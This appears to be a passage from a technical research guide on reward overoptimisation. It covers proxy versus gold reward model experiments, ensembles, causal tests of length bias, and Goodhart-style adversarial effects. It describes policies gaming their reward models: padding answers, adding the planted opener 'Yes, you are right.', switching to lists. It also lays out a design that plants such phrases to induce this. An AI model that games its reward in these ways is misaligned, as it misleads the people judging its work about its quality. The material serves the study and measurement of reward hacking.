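The most useful design trains proxies of several sizes on several numbers of labels, and repeats each combination with new random seeds and new samples of labels.

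| Change | If the labels are too few | If the proxy is too small |
|---|---|---|
| More labels, same proxy size | Error keeps shrinking | Error levels off |
| Larger proxy, same labels | Error may shrink or grow | Error shrinks |
| New sample with the same number of labels | Errors on individual responses change | Errors stay much the same |
| New seed, same labels | Errors may change | Errors stay much the same |

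A larger proxy can reduce estimation error as well, because a larger pretrained model may learn more from each label. If a larger proxy does better, that alone is therefore weak evidence that the smaller one lacked capacity. The experimenter also has to check that the smaller proxy stops improving as labels are added.

Suppose a proxy's error variance on new responses is 0.50 with 10,000 labels, 0.30 with 40,000 and 0.20 with 160,000. These values fit the curve

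error variance = 0.10 + 0.40 × √(10,000 / number of labels)

The 0.10 floor is an estimate of the approximation error at that proxy size. If a larger proxy has a lower floor, the smaller one was too small. A curve with three unknowns will fit the results from three label counts exactly, so checking its shape takes at least four label counts. The experimenter should repeat the calculation for the top 1% of responses by proxy score, since the floor may be much higher there than for ordinary responses.

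Repeated training runs can separate the error into more parts. Suppose each proxy's error has a variance of 0.50, with all scores on a common scale and the average for each prompt set to zero. If two proxies are trained on the same labels with different seeds, and the difference between their scores has a variance of 0.20, the seed contributes 0.10 to each proxy's error variance. If their label samples also differ and the variance of the difference is 0.60, seed and sample together contribute 0.30 to each. The remaining 0.20 comes from error that all the proxies share.

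That shared error may come from having too few labels rather than from approximation error. If every sample of 10,000 comparisons contains hardly any long responses, all the proxies may misjudge long responses in the same way, even though a million comparisons would correct the error. The grid therefore needs to vary the number of labels as well as resample them.

A grid of five label counts, three proxy sizes, three label samples and two seeds would require 90 proxies. For best-of-n, all of them can score the same pool of responses, and the gold model scores the pool only once. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on Nvidia A100 processors to generate and score 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The grid would add the compute for training each proxy and scoring the pool with it, but wouldn't need new responses.

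### The 2022 sweeps

Gao and colleagues varied the proxy's size while holding the number of labels at 90,000, and larger proxies led to better gold scores. The best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of proxy size.

A second sweep fixed the proxy at 12 million parameters and varied the number of labels. More labels gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, but the coefficients changed less regularly than in the size sweep.

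With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size scored barely better than chance. If capacity had been the main constraint, larger proxies should have passed this threshold with far fewer comparisons than smaller ones, but they didn't. The proxies therefore had too few labels or too little training. The team warned that some of their other internal results contradicted this finding, so the threshold may be specific to their setup.

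To test whether the proxies had received too few training updates, the researchers trained some once on 2,000 comparisons, some four times on the same 2,000, and others once on 8,000. The table gives the validation loss, which is higher when a proxy assigns a lower probability to the recorded winner. A proxy that always predicts 50% has a loss of log 2, or 0.6931.

| Training data | Validation loss | Improvement on guessing |
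|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.6861 | 0.0070 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.6839 | 0.0093 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.6549 | 0.0383 |

Three extra passes reduced the loss only about 7% as much as 6,000 new comparisons did. The extra passes didn't change the gold score, while the new comparisons improved it substantially. This is good evidence that the proxies needed more labels rather than more updates. However, the team chose these label counts because they fall on either side of the sharp improvement, so extra passes might matter more or less with larger datasets.

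Above the threshold, all sizes improved with more labels, and larger proxies generally improved faster. The advantage of large proxies at 90,000 labels could therefore come from greater capacity, from learning more per label or from both. Either explanation fits the greater robustness that Gao and colleagues inferred from the decline in beta. For best-of-n, they charted the maximum gold score for every combination of size and label count but didn't estimate where each size would level off.

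### Up to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues studied the effect of label count more systematically. Their theory starts from the fact that M comparisons contain at most 2M different responses. It assumes that labels carry no information about any other response, and that only a fraction p of all responses suits a given prompt. A policy can then do no better than choose the best of about 2pM labelled responses. If gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and K is the KL distance available to the policy, the gain in gold score is at most:

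σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

The useful KL distance therefore grows very slowly with the number of labels. Ten times as many labels support only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation.

This theory has no approximation error, because the proxy can be any function of the labels. It predicts that a proxy with enough capacity will keep improving in proportion to √(log M). A proxy that reached its capacity limit would level off instead.

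To test the prediction, the team took ten proxies of each size, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They recorded each proxy's peak gold gain under best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, and under exponential tilting, and fitted a + b√(log M) to the peaks. The table shows the proportion of variation the fit explained.

| Proxy parameters | Labels | Best-of-n | Exponential tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
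| 0.6 billion | Hard | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| 0.6 billion | Sampled | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Hard | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 1.7 billion | Sampled | 96.3% | 95.3% |
| 4 billion | Hard | 97.2% | 97.0% |

For the smallest proxy with hard labels under best-of-n, growth proportional to √M explained 80.3% of the variation and growth proportional to M explained 57.1%. Growth proportional to log M explained 99.0%, almost as much as the predicted √(log M), and did slightly better than √(log M) with sampled labels. The two are hard to separate because √(log M) rises only from 2.53 to 3.55 over the whole experiment, and log M is nearly linear in √(log M) over that range. Statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies with hard labels, but not for the smallest.

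Both fitted curves, log M and √(log M), grow without limit. If the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy had reached its capacity well before 300,000 comparisons, its peaks would have levelled off and neither curve would have fitted so closely. So the proxy still seems to have had too few labels, even though the gold model was 117 times larger. If the trend continued, doubling the labels to 600,000 would add about 9% of the gain achieved between 600 and 300,000.

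The measured effect of label count includes the effect of longer training, because each proxy made a single pass through its data. With 600 comparisons per update, the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest allowed 500. The four-pass test from 2022 suggests that label count matters more than training length, but one update may be too few for a proxy to learn all it can from 600 comparisons. Training for several passes on the smaller datasets would show how much of the curve is due to the number of updates.

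The percentages also don't show how much a larger proxy helped. A proxy can follow its own fitted curve closely whether its gold score peaks high or low, so a test of capacity has to compare the peaks at the same label count. The peaks don't show how quickly the gold score falls afterwards.

### Larger judges on the same labels

Raychev and colleagues varied proxy size while keeping the same set of about 21,800 gold-labelled pairs. They compared Thinking judges, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, with Answer-Only judges, which give only the verdict. The gold model judged stories from different policies head to head, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

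With a policy and an Answer-Only judge of 4 billion parameters each, the average rating of the five best points in training was 1,467. It rose to 1,513 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,630 with a 14-billion-parameter one. The effect of size was less consistent for Thinking judges, with an average of 1,488 at 8 billion parameters and 1,437 at 14 billion.

In a statistical fit across 16 combinations of judge and policy, each doubling of judge size was associated with 136 more Elo points for Answer-Only judges and 116 more for Thinking judges. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 136 points means winning about 69% of contests. The team described the fit as a summary of a sparse grid, not a prediction of what another doubling would achieve.

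The experiment shows that proxy size can matter a lot, even when the proxy is already larger than the policy. It doesn't show why, because it used a fixed number of labels. A 14-billion-parameter judge may represent preferences that a 4-billion-parameter one can't, or it may need fewer labels to learn the same preferences.

A grid should also hold policy size fixed. In the 2022 experiment, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. Raychev and colleagues did find a difference with a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge: an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 of training, a 4-billion one at about step 320, and smaller ones near the end of the 460 steps. If larger policies covered less KL distance in the same number of steps, as in 2022, differences in speed don't explain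 this. But the two experiments used different training algorithms and kinds of proxy, so their results aren't directly comparable.

### Equal loss and unequal robustness

Gao and colleagues hypothesised that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and number of labels. If so, an experimenter could predict robustness without knowing whether a proxy's errors came from too few labels or too small a model. The team plotted validation loss against the gold score of the best-of-1,000 pick and described the result as weak evidence for the hypothesis.

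Later experiments found exceptions. Coste and colleagues trained five 44-million-parameter proxies on identical hard labels. The one with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimise under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. The losses differed only slightly, but the hypothesis would suggest the opposite order.

Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge at several points during its training and used each version to train a policy. The judge agreed with the gold model on 79.2% of held-out pairs after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, yet the 250-step version trained the better policy. Answer-Only judges were also less accurate than Thinking judges of the same size, but produced a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two types of judge were also trained differently, so accuracy wasn't the only difference between them.

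The 2022 result may still hold for averages. Most points on that chart are averages over several seeds, which would hide differences between individual proxies like those in the Coste experiment. The chart also covers only n = 1,000, and two proxies with equal gold scores there could diverge at higher n if only one of them badly overrates very rare responses.

### Ensembles as a probe

Researchers usually build ensembles, which combine the scores of several proxies, to reduce overoptimisation, but ensembles can also help locate the source of an error. Averaging k proxies that differ only in their seeds divides the variance due to the seed by k and leaves the rest unchanged. In the example with a total error variance of 0.50, averaging five proxies trained on the same labels would reduce it only to 0.42. If the proxies also had different label samples, averaging would reduce it to 0.26.

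Coste and colleagues combined the scores of five proxies trained on the same labels by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. With hard labels, none of these methods overoptimised under best-of-n up to n = 12,500, and the final gold score was up to about 30% higher than the average for single proxies. With 25% of the labels flipped, the improvement was as much as 75%, but the mean, unlike the other two methods, still overoptimised.

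The team found it difficult to observe overoptimisation with hard labels at the values of n they could test, so they used flipped labels to make it more visible. Random flips average out, so unlimited flipped labels would lead to nearly the same ranking as unlimited hard ones, and the proxy's capacity is the same in both cases. The additional decline with flipped labels must therefore come mainly from estimation error. Independent normal noise could only have made the gold score lag, so this error was more harmful than such noise.

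Averaging the five proxies could have failed to prevent overoptimisation for two reasons. It leaves a fifth of the variance that comes from the seeds and all of the error that the proxies share, including anything they learned from the same flipped labels. Taking the minimum and penalising variance both prevented the decline, so the proxies probably disagreed about many of the responses that lowered the gold score. This suggests that the seeds caused the error but doesn't prove it, because proxies tend to disagree more on unusual responses, and a method that avoids such responses will also avoid some shared errors.

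A larger ensemble would help settle the question. Averaging 20 proxies would leave only a twentieth of the seed variance, so if the mean still overoptimised as much, shared error would be the likely cause. The team found that ensembles of four and five usually performed similarly, but the remaining seed variance falls only from a quarter to a fifth between those sizes, which is too small a change to test the explanation.

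Averaging also helped the largest proxies most. With flipped labels and best-of-12,500, responses chosen by the mean score of five proxies beat those chosen by single proxies in 57.7% of comparisons at 7 million parameters, 57.8% at 44 million and 72.3% at 1.3 billion. This suggests that more of the largest proxies' error depended on the seed, perhaps because larger models memorise more of the wrong labels over five passes.

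During reinforcement learning, the five proxies' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. When the team optimised the mean of proxies trained on hard labels, the variance among the scores almost tripled. With flipped labels, the variance started much higher and rose by about 2.5 times.

In practice, giving every proxy the same labels makes sense because labels are expensive and splitting a dataset makes each proxy less accurate. In a gold reward model experiment, generating new labels takes only computing time, so each proxy can have its own full set. Comparing ensembles trained on shared labels with ensembles trained on separate labels would show how much of the error comes from the particular labels.

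An ensemble whose members share a network takes less compute but is less suitable as a probe. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) compared three separate proxies with one network that had three scoring layers. Using the lowest of the three scores produced policies with similar gold scores in both cases. But the three scoring layers share any error in how the rest of the network represents a response, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that a score is right.

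### Errors from shared pretraining

Proxies can also share errors because they started from the same pretrained model. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied this by pretraining the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stay true to the source.

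This experiment trained its proxies on human annotations, unlike a gold reward model experiment. Its reference was a larger T5 model trained on the same annotations.

For each task and model size, the 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points, but optimisation exposed their disagreements. When one reward model chose the best of n responses, the others scored its choice lower than it did, and the gap was larger for reward models with a different pretraining seed. On the Reddit and assistant tasks, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses from the same 16 more than half the time. These disagreements persisted in larger models.

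Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. As training continued on the Reddit task, the reward models agreed less about how to rank the policy's summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the pretraining seeds differed.

Reward models of the same size and architecture have the same capacity, so approximation error doesn't explain why they disagreed. The annotations didn't determine how to score some responses, and reward models built from different pretrained models scored them differently. Labels on the unusual responses would probably resolve many of these disagreements, so they are a form of estimation error. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed will miss much of this error. For the largest reward models on the Reddit task, the policy's summaries beat those of the initial policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five fine-tuning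 seeds, and 90% with an ensemble of five pretraining seeds.

Some errors persisted even when the reward models in an ensemble had different pretraining seeds. On the assistant task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the training data were in list form, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's responses were. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length. All the reward models gave higher scores for these changes, so neither averaging their scores nor penalizing disagreement could prevent them.

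Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble can measure uncertainty well near its training data and still be confidently wrong far from it, because every member extrapolates in the same way. The five pretraining runs used different samples of text from the same collection, and the models had the same architecture. The experiment doesn't show whether the errors came from the text collection, the architecture or the annotations.

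### A gold model from the same family

If the proxies can share errors with one another, they can also share them with the gold model. Suppose C is what the labels have taught the proxy correctly, and F is a bias that all models from one family have on unfamiliar responses, such as extra points for neat lists. A gold model and a proxy from that family would give:

gold score = C + F

proxy score = C + F + e

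Subtracting the gold score from the proxy score leaves only e. If the gold model came from another family with a different bias F′, the proxy error would be F − F′ + e. If the terms are independent, each bias has variance 0.2 and e has variance 0.1, the measured error variance would be 0.1 with the gold model from the same family and 0.5 with the one from another family. The proxy is equally biased in both cases, but its bias doesn't count as error when the gold model shares it.

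Ahmed and colleagues used this kind of design, with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, both from the OPT family. The gold score still rose and then fell when they optimised a single proxy, so a shared family doesn't hide every error. Coste and colleagues reproduced the 2022 pattern with a gold model from a different family, so overoptimisation doesn't require a shared one. A shared family could still make the decline look smaller or start later.

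Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of this when they checked their results with PaLM 2, a Google model that hadn't been trained on their preference data. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than the larger T5 model they used as a reference. They attribute the difference to the preference data that the T5 reference shared with the reward models. But the T5 models also shared an architecture and a pretraining corpus, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the shared preference data from the effect of those similarities.

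Raychev and colleagues used only Qwen3 models, and both their gold model and their Answer-Only judges gave verdicts without reasoning. They suggest that on unfamiliar stories, fine-tuned judges might increasingly follow the preferences of their original models. If so, part of the Answer-Only advantage could come from biases shared with the gold model. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated point of an Answer-Only run began with the same line, so very repetitive writing could still get a high gold rating.

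They also used a much larger Qwen3 model to compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of run. It chose the Answer-Only story in 42 of them (52.5%), too close to an even split to confirm the advantage. Because the judge was also a Qwen3 model, the comparison couldn't rule out shared bias either.

A better test uses two families, with a gold model and a proxy from each. The experimenter trains each proxy separately on each gold model's labels and measures the share of the possible gold gain that each trained proxy achieves. Suppose the proxies achieve 80% and 78% with gold models from their own families, but 70% and 66% with gold models from the other family. The average advantage of a shared family is 11 percentage points. Each proxy and each gold model appears once in each group, so a better proxy or an easily imitated gold model can't produce this difference on its own. If the advantage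 grows with n, sharing a family masks errors that optimisation would otherwise expose.

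## Test for a causal effect

Best-of-n can choose the longer responses among those the initial policy writes, but reinforcement learning can teach the policy to write longer ones. If better responses are usually longer but extra length doesn't improve them, the two methods can reach the same proxy score with very different gold scores. An experimenter can detect this by editing responses and rescoring them.

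### A disagreement over selection

Gao and colleagues use the term "causal" for selection as well as intervention. In their example, informative answers tend to be both better and longer, so the proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation produces longer answers that are no better. They treat noise as a special case, because it also correlates with the proxy score without affecting the gold score.

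Manheim and Garrabrant call a Goodhart effect causal only when it involves an intervention. In one of their models, the metric has two causes, the goal and something unrelated to it. Selecting for a high metric without intervening also selects for the unrelated cause, which acts as extra noise and makes the regressional effect worse. If that cause has a different distribution from the noise the optimiser assumed, the effect may be extremal instead.

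Selection alone cannot produce the example from Gao and colleagues. If informativeness makes answers both longer and better, the initial policy's longer answers are better on average, so selecting them raises the gold score. Quality stays the same only if something lengthens the answers without making them more informative.

### What the policy can change

A prompt and its response determine both the gold score and the proxy score. The proxy stays fixed during optimisation, so neither score affects the other.

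This structure permits two of the three kinds of intervention that Manheim and Garrabrant describe:

- **Shared cause.** Reinforcement learning can act on one, because the text it changes is a cause of both scores.
- **Intermediary.** Nothing lies between the two scores, but an intermediary appears if we divide the text into features. Suppose the gold score depends only on informativeness, and the initial policy writes more when it has more to say. Length then lies between informativeness and the proxy score, and padding changes length alone. With human labels, the annotator's impression of a response would be another intermediary.
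- **Metric manipulation.** The policy can't set the proxy score directly, because it can only write text.

### Longer answers, chosen or padded

Let I be a response's informativeness, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1 across the initial policy's responses. The gold score is I. Length, measured from its average, is I plus independent noise of equal variance, and everything is normally distributed. If the proxy can detect only length, its best prediction of the gold score is half the length:

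length = I + noise

proxy score = length / 2

Responses of length 3 from the initial policy have a proxy score of 1.5. Their average gold score is also 1.5, because informativeness accounts for half of their extra length on average. Selecting them therefore gives the full gain that the proxy predicts.

Padding responses of average length by 3 each raises their proxy score from 0 to 1.5 but leaves their average gold score at zero. Statisticians distinguish what we expect after observing X, written P(Y | X), from what we expect after setting X, written P(Y | do(X)). In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) argues that reward hacking happens because reward models learn P(Y | X) when optimisation depends on P(Y | do(X)). He offers no experiment, but experiments with gold reward models are unusually well suited to testing the claim because the experimenter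 can set the length and compute the new gold score.

Padding in this example makes the gold score lag but never fall, so Gao and colleagues are right that such an effect could look like a regressional one on a chart. The size of the lag differs, however. The slope of gold on proxy, measured on the initial policy's responses, is 1 here. This slope correctly predicts the gold score under best-of-n but greatly overestimates it under padding.

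### Is reinforcement learning selection?

Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that best-of-n returns only texts that the initial policy sampled, whereas training can make a text common that the initial policy would almost never have sampled. A language model normally gives every permitted text a nonzero probability, so any trained policy can be described as a reweighting of the initial one. This makes the distinction between selection and intervention less obvious.

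A more useful distinction is whether optimization reweights responses based only on their proxy scores. If it does, two responses to a prompt with the same proxy score keep their relative probabilities, so the average gold score at each proxy score stays the same as under the initial policy. This holds for best-of-n and for the ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It doesn't hold for padding, which makes uninformative long responses more common relative to informative ones of the same length.

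The table compares three ways to raise the average proxy score by 1.5 in the length example:

| Change to the policy | KL distance (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight responses by an exponential function of proxy score | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Pad every response by 3 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Add 3 units of information, which lengthens the response by 3 | 4.5 | 3 |

The last row shows that an intervention can also do better than selection. A policy that learns to include more information gets twice the gold score that the proxy predicts. A policy may add both information and filler, so a gold score above what selection would give doesn't rule out padding.

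Gao and colleagues measured a greater KL distance under reinforcement learning, which is consistent with training that does more than reweight outputs by proxy score. But they note that a policy can also change in ways unrelated to the proxy or gold score, which increases KL distance without causing any Goodhart effect.

### Compare the optimisers at equal proxy score

Gao and colleagues compared gold scores at equal proxy scores and found that reinforcement learning scored lower than best-of-n at first but later reached a higher peak. The early lag resembles padding in the length example, and the later advantage resembles added information.

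The comparison can't establish whether reinforcement learning produces unfamiliar text on which the proxy makes new errors, or raises proxy scores a lot on some prompts and little on others. If the relation between proxy and gold scores is curved, such uneven gains can give two policies with the same average proxy score different average gold scores, even if both only select among existing outputs.

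Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL distance, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score but didn't measurably improve the gold score. If the penalty had replaced padding with ideal reweighting in the length example, both scores would have risen to 2.12 at 4.5 nats, the proxy from 1.5 and gold from zero. The penalty evidently didn't make training work like this reweighting. They warn that the result could depend heavily on their training settings.

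Matching individual responses instead of averages can make the comparison more informative. For each prompt, the experimenter groups both policies' responses by proxy score and compares the policies' gold scores within each group. Any difference beyond sampling error shows that training did more than select on the proxy score. If the trained policy's gold scores are lower, matching on length as well may help explain why. The test isn't possible where the two policies' proxy scores don't overlap.

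### Edit the length and score again

Researchers can test whether padding raises a response's score by taking a sample of responses, writing a longer version of each with the same content, and scoring both versions with the proxy and gold reward models.

| Proxy score when only length increases | Gold score when only length increases | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Unchanged | Padding can cause a causal effect |
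| Rises | Falls | Padding can also make the gold score fall |
| Rises | Rises | Padding helps by the experiment's own standard |
| Unchanged or falls | Any | The proxy doesn't reward extra length itself |

These results show what padding would do, but not whether the policy padded its responses. To test this, the experimenter can shorten the trained policy's responses to about the length the initial policy would have used, while keeping their content. If most of the gain in proxy score disappears and the gold score barely changes, the gain came largely from length.

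Changing only the length of a response is difficult. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to rewrite responses with one attribute changed, and found that it often changed other things too. In one test, they added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote one of these reviews to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points.

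Their solution is to rewrite twice. Changing the review back to begin with a vowel left the typos corrected and the reward at −5.6, so the two rewrites correctly showed no effect. For each response, the method calculates:

effect = reward of the rewrite with the attribute − reward of the rewrite without it

The method measures the difference in reward between a rewrite of the original response and a rewrite of that rewrite. The average difference over many responses estimates the causal effect if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward adds to that of everything else. As the team added more typos, its estimate stayed close to zero, while the single-rewrite comparison and the comparison of original reviews became increasingly wrong.

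In tests of several leading reward models, length appeared to have a much larger effect in the plain comparison than with double rewriting. This suggests that much of what people call length bias comes from other differences between long and short responses. So if proxy scores rise with length across the initial policy's responses, an experimenter can't conclude that padding a response would raise its score.

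Length is hard to isolate even with double rewriting. A model may add facts when it lengthens a response and remove them when it shortens one, so the unintended changes depend on the direction of the rewrite and don't cancel. The experimenter should check that both versions make the same claims, or pad the response with plain restatements instead of asking a model to rewrite it freely.

Two other papers describe rewriting methods that aim to change only one attribute. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) prompts a model to identify what affects an attribute, then improve that attribute and preserve everything else. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated direct rewrites 9.38 out of 10 for adding an attribute but only 7.97 for removing one. Rewrites guided by evidence scored 9.60 for adding and 9.32 for removing. These are a model's ratings, so they don't prove that nothing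 else changed.

In a gold reward model experiment, the proxy and gold models can both score the same rewrites. Applying the formula to proxy error instead of reward gives the effect of length on proxy error. Reber and colleagues caution that it isn't clear how a reward model's sensitivity to an attribute affects a policy trained against that model. This is another reason to also edit the trained policy's responses.

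### Causal reward models

Several teams have tried to train reward models that ignore features such as length. Some of their tests change a feature, while others only measure how rewards vary with it.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts responses into groups by length and penalizes differences between the groups' reward distributions during training. A model trained this way should give long and short responses similar rewards overall. The paper explains that this is necessary but not sufficient for its goal, which is that changing only a response's length leaves its reward the same.

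Even that depends on their assumption that length is unrelated to the parts of a response it doesn't affect. In the length example, a proxy equal to I would be perfect, and padding wouldn't change its score. The penalty would still apply to it, because informative responses are longer. Removing the correlation with length would turn this proxy into I − length/2, whose correlation with the gold score is only 0.71. Wang and colleagues also tested a conditional version, which applies the penalty separately to winning and losing responses.

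To study flattery, the researchers put the phrase "Yes, you are right." at the start of the winning response in 80% of training comparisons and the losing response in the other 20%. They trained policies with reinforcement learning and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts. That share fell to 62.64% with the basic penalty and 19.78% with the conditional one. The experiment shows that the reward model affects how often the policy uses the phrase. It doesn't show how the phrase affects response quality, because the researchers didn't add it to finished responses and score them with a gold model.

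When 50 responses per prompt were ranked by reward, stronger penalties moved shorter responses up the ranking. This length test is correlational because the shorter responses could also have differed in content.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides a reward model's internal representation of a response into two parts. Only one part determines the reward, and training discourages the other from containing information that predicts preferences. The average reward for mathematical solutions hardly varied with length (the standard deviation across length groups was 0.03). This is again a correlational result, so editing a solution's length might still change its reward.

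Their test of a stock phrase does include an intervention. They planted "Sure, here is the response:" in the training data, much as Wang and colleagues did, then added it to test responses with a probability of 30%. Compared with models trained on unaltered data, the standard reward model's average accuracy was 11.4 percentage points lower, and the new model's was 1.7 points lower. Adding a phrase to finished text changes little else, so the result is good evidence that the new model relied less on the phrase.

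Yang and colleagues also trained policies on mathematics, with final-answer accuracy as the gold score. Average accuracy on the two main benchmarks was 74.0% with the new reward model, 67.8% with the standard one, and 48.0% with a third that filters its representation without dividing it. Accuracy was 66.9% for the reference model without reinforcement learning. These results show that the choice of reward model affects accuracy, but not which features the policies exploited. The new method also limits how much information the reward can use, which could help against errors of any kind.

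*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the design that a gold reward model experiment needs. In one task, a model recommends one of two invented hotels. A hotel's value depends on price, distance, star rating and a fixed random term. Seven other fields, such as the building's age, correlate with its value but don't affect it. The researchers created "ties", pairs of equal value, by replacing those seven fields in a preferred hotel's profile. They then gave each version an equal chance of being labelled the winner.

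They trained 1-billion-parameter models by DPO on ordinary comparisons and ties, then tested them with the correlation reversed. Accuracy was 74.6% after adding 500 randomly chosen ties and 92.1% after adding the 500 ties to which the original model assigned the largest reward difference. In a second task, where the irrelevant feature was the number of emojis, the figures were 59.3% and 68.4%. The edits that create the ties are interventions, but the test measures accuracy when a correlation changes, and no policy had a chance to exploit the fields.

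### Build a setup that produces the effect

A planted phrase can turn these designs into a direct test. The experimenter picks an opening phrase and deletes it from every response before the gold model scores it, so adding the phrase can never change the gold score. The remaining steps are:

1. Train the initial policy to open half its responses with the phrase, regardless of their quality.
2. Generate pairs of responses, remove the phrase, and draw each winner at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities.
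3. Add the phrase to the winner in 80% of pairs and to the loser in the other 20%, then train the proxy.
4. Train a control proxy on the same comparisons, with the phrase equally likely to be on the winner or the loser.

Suppose the response with the phrase has a gold score Δ points higher than the other. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that it won are Δ + log 4. With enough capacity and unlimited labels, the first proxy would therefore learn:

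proxy score = gold score + 1.39 if the response has the phrase

No amount of extra data or capacity would remove the 1.39 points, because they are the correct prediction for these labels. Moya and colleagues likewise report that reliance on irrelevant features can persist with unlimited data. Under the control labels, however, a proxy able to match the gold model would give the phrase no weight. Hard labels would weaken the design, because such a proxy could predict every winner without the phrase.

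The same error in the proxy should now affect the two optimisers differently. If gold scores are normally distributed with a variance of 1 for each prompt, best-of-2 raises the average proxy score by 0.69 and the average gold score by 0.46. The gold score rises less because the phrase acts as noise when best-of-2 selects among finished responses, which is a regressional effect. A policy that learns only to add the phrase every time also raises its proxy score by 0.69, but its gold score doesn't change. This effect is causal because the policy changes its text.

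In a real run, the policy would probably improve its content while learning the phrase, so its gold score wouldn't stay at zero. The experimenter can measure the phrase's contribution by deleting it from the trained policy's responses and rescoring them with the proxy. Reinforcement learning against the control proxy shows how much of the remaining lag is unrelated to the planted correlation.

The gap caused by the phrase stops growing once every response includes it. Emojis would allow a larger gap because a policy can keep adding them. Removing emojis before the gold model scores a response prevents them from lowering the gold score directly, but under a length limit they could eventually displace useful content. The experimenter can avoid this by excluding emojis from the length limit or by using a phrase that can appear only once.

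## Decide whether an adversarial effect is possible

An adversarial effect requires an agent that pursues a different goal from the one the metric is meant to measure. A policy can learn to pad its answers without having any goal of its own, because training reinforces whatever raises the proxy score. Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial effects into two groups. In adversarial misalignment, the agent acts independently, knowing how the regulator will select. In a cobra effect, the regulator rewards the agent for the metric, and the agent's response breaks the link between the metric and the regulator's goal.

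### An agent that selects first

Their model of adversarial misalignment takes its name from Campbell's law. The social scientist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on an indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. In the model, the regulator has a goal G_R and a metric M_R, and the agent has a goal G_A and a metric M_A:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A × X

The agent sees which metric the regulator will use, and removes states that score low on the agent's own metric, M_A, before the regulator selects. A factor X raises the regulator's metric, M_R, without serving the regulator's goal, G_R. In a gold reward model experiment, G_R would be the gold score, M_R the proxy score and X the proxy error.

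Suppose G_R, G_A and X are independent standard normal variables. Across all states, the correlation between G_A and M_A is zero, because multiplying G_A by X is as likely to reverse its sign as to keep it. The regulator then keeps the top 1% of states by M_R. X averages 1.88 in those states and is positive in 99.5% of them, so M_A is nearly always G_A times a positive number, and the correlation rises to 0.93. If the regulator kept the top 10% instead, the correlation would be 0.85.

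Manheim and Garrabrant claim a starting correlation of zero for any normally distributed X, but this holds only when X has a mean of zero. If the mean were 1, the correlation across all states would be 0.71.

The agent can exploit this by acting before the regulator. Suppose it removes the half of the states in which M_A is negative. In the remaining states, G_A and X are either both positive or both negative, so G_A still averages zero. The regulator's top 1% then comes almost entirely from the states where both are positive, which raises the average of G_A to 0.79. If the agent had removed nothing, the average would have stayed at zero after the regulator's selection.

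This doesn't affect the regulator's own goal. G_R and X have the same distributions as before and are still independent, so a chart of gold against proxy scores would look the same with or without the agent.

A stricter agent can lower the average G_R. If the agent keeps only the top 10% of states by M_A, and the regulator keeps the top half of those by M_R, G_R averages 0.33 instead of 0.56. The states the agent keeps mostly have large positive or large negative values of X, so the regulator's choice depends more on X and less on G_R. If the regulator keeps only the top 1%, the loss disappears, because nearly all the top-ranked states then have a high X and differ mainly in G_R.

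On a chart, the harm from a stricter agent could look like an ordinary proxy error. To identify an adversarial effect, the experimenter therefore needs to know the agent's goal and measure that too.

### An agent that responds to a reward

In a cobra effect, the regulator changes the agent's goal by adding the metric to it:

agent's new goal = agent's original goal + M_R

In the normal cobra effect, the agent intervenes by changing something that affects the metric and that the regulator either didn't observe or assumed was constant. In the story of the bounty on dead cobras, this was the number of snakes that people bred.

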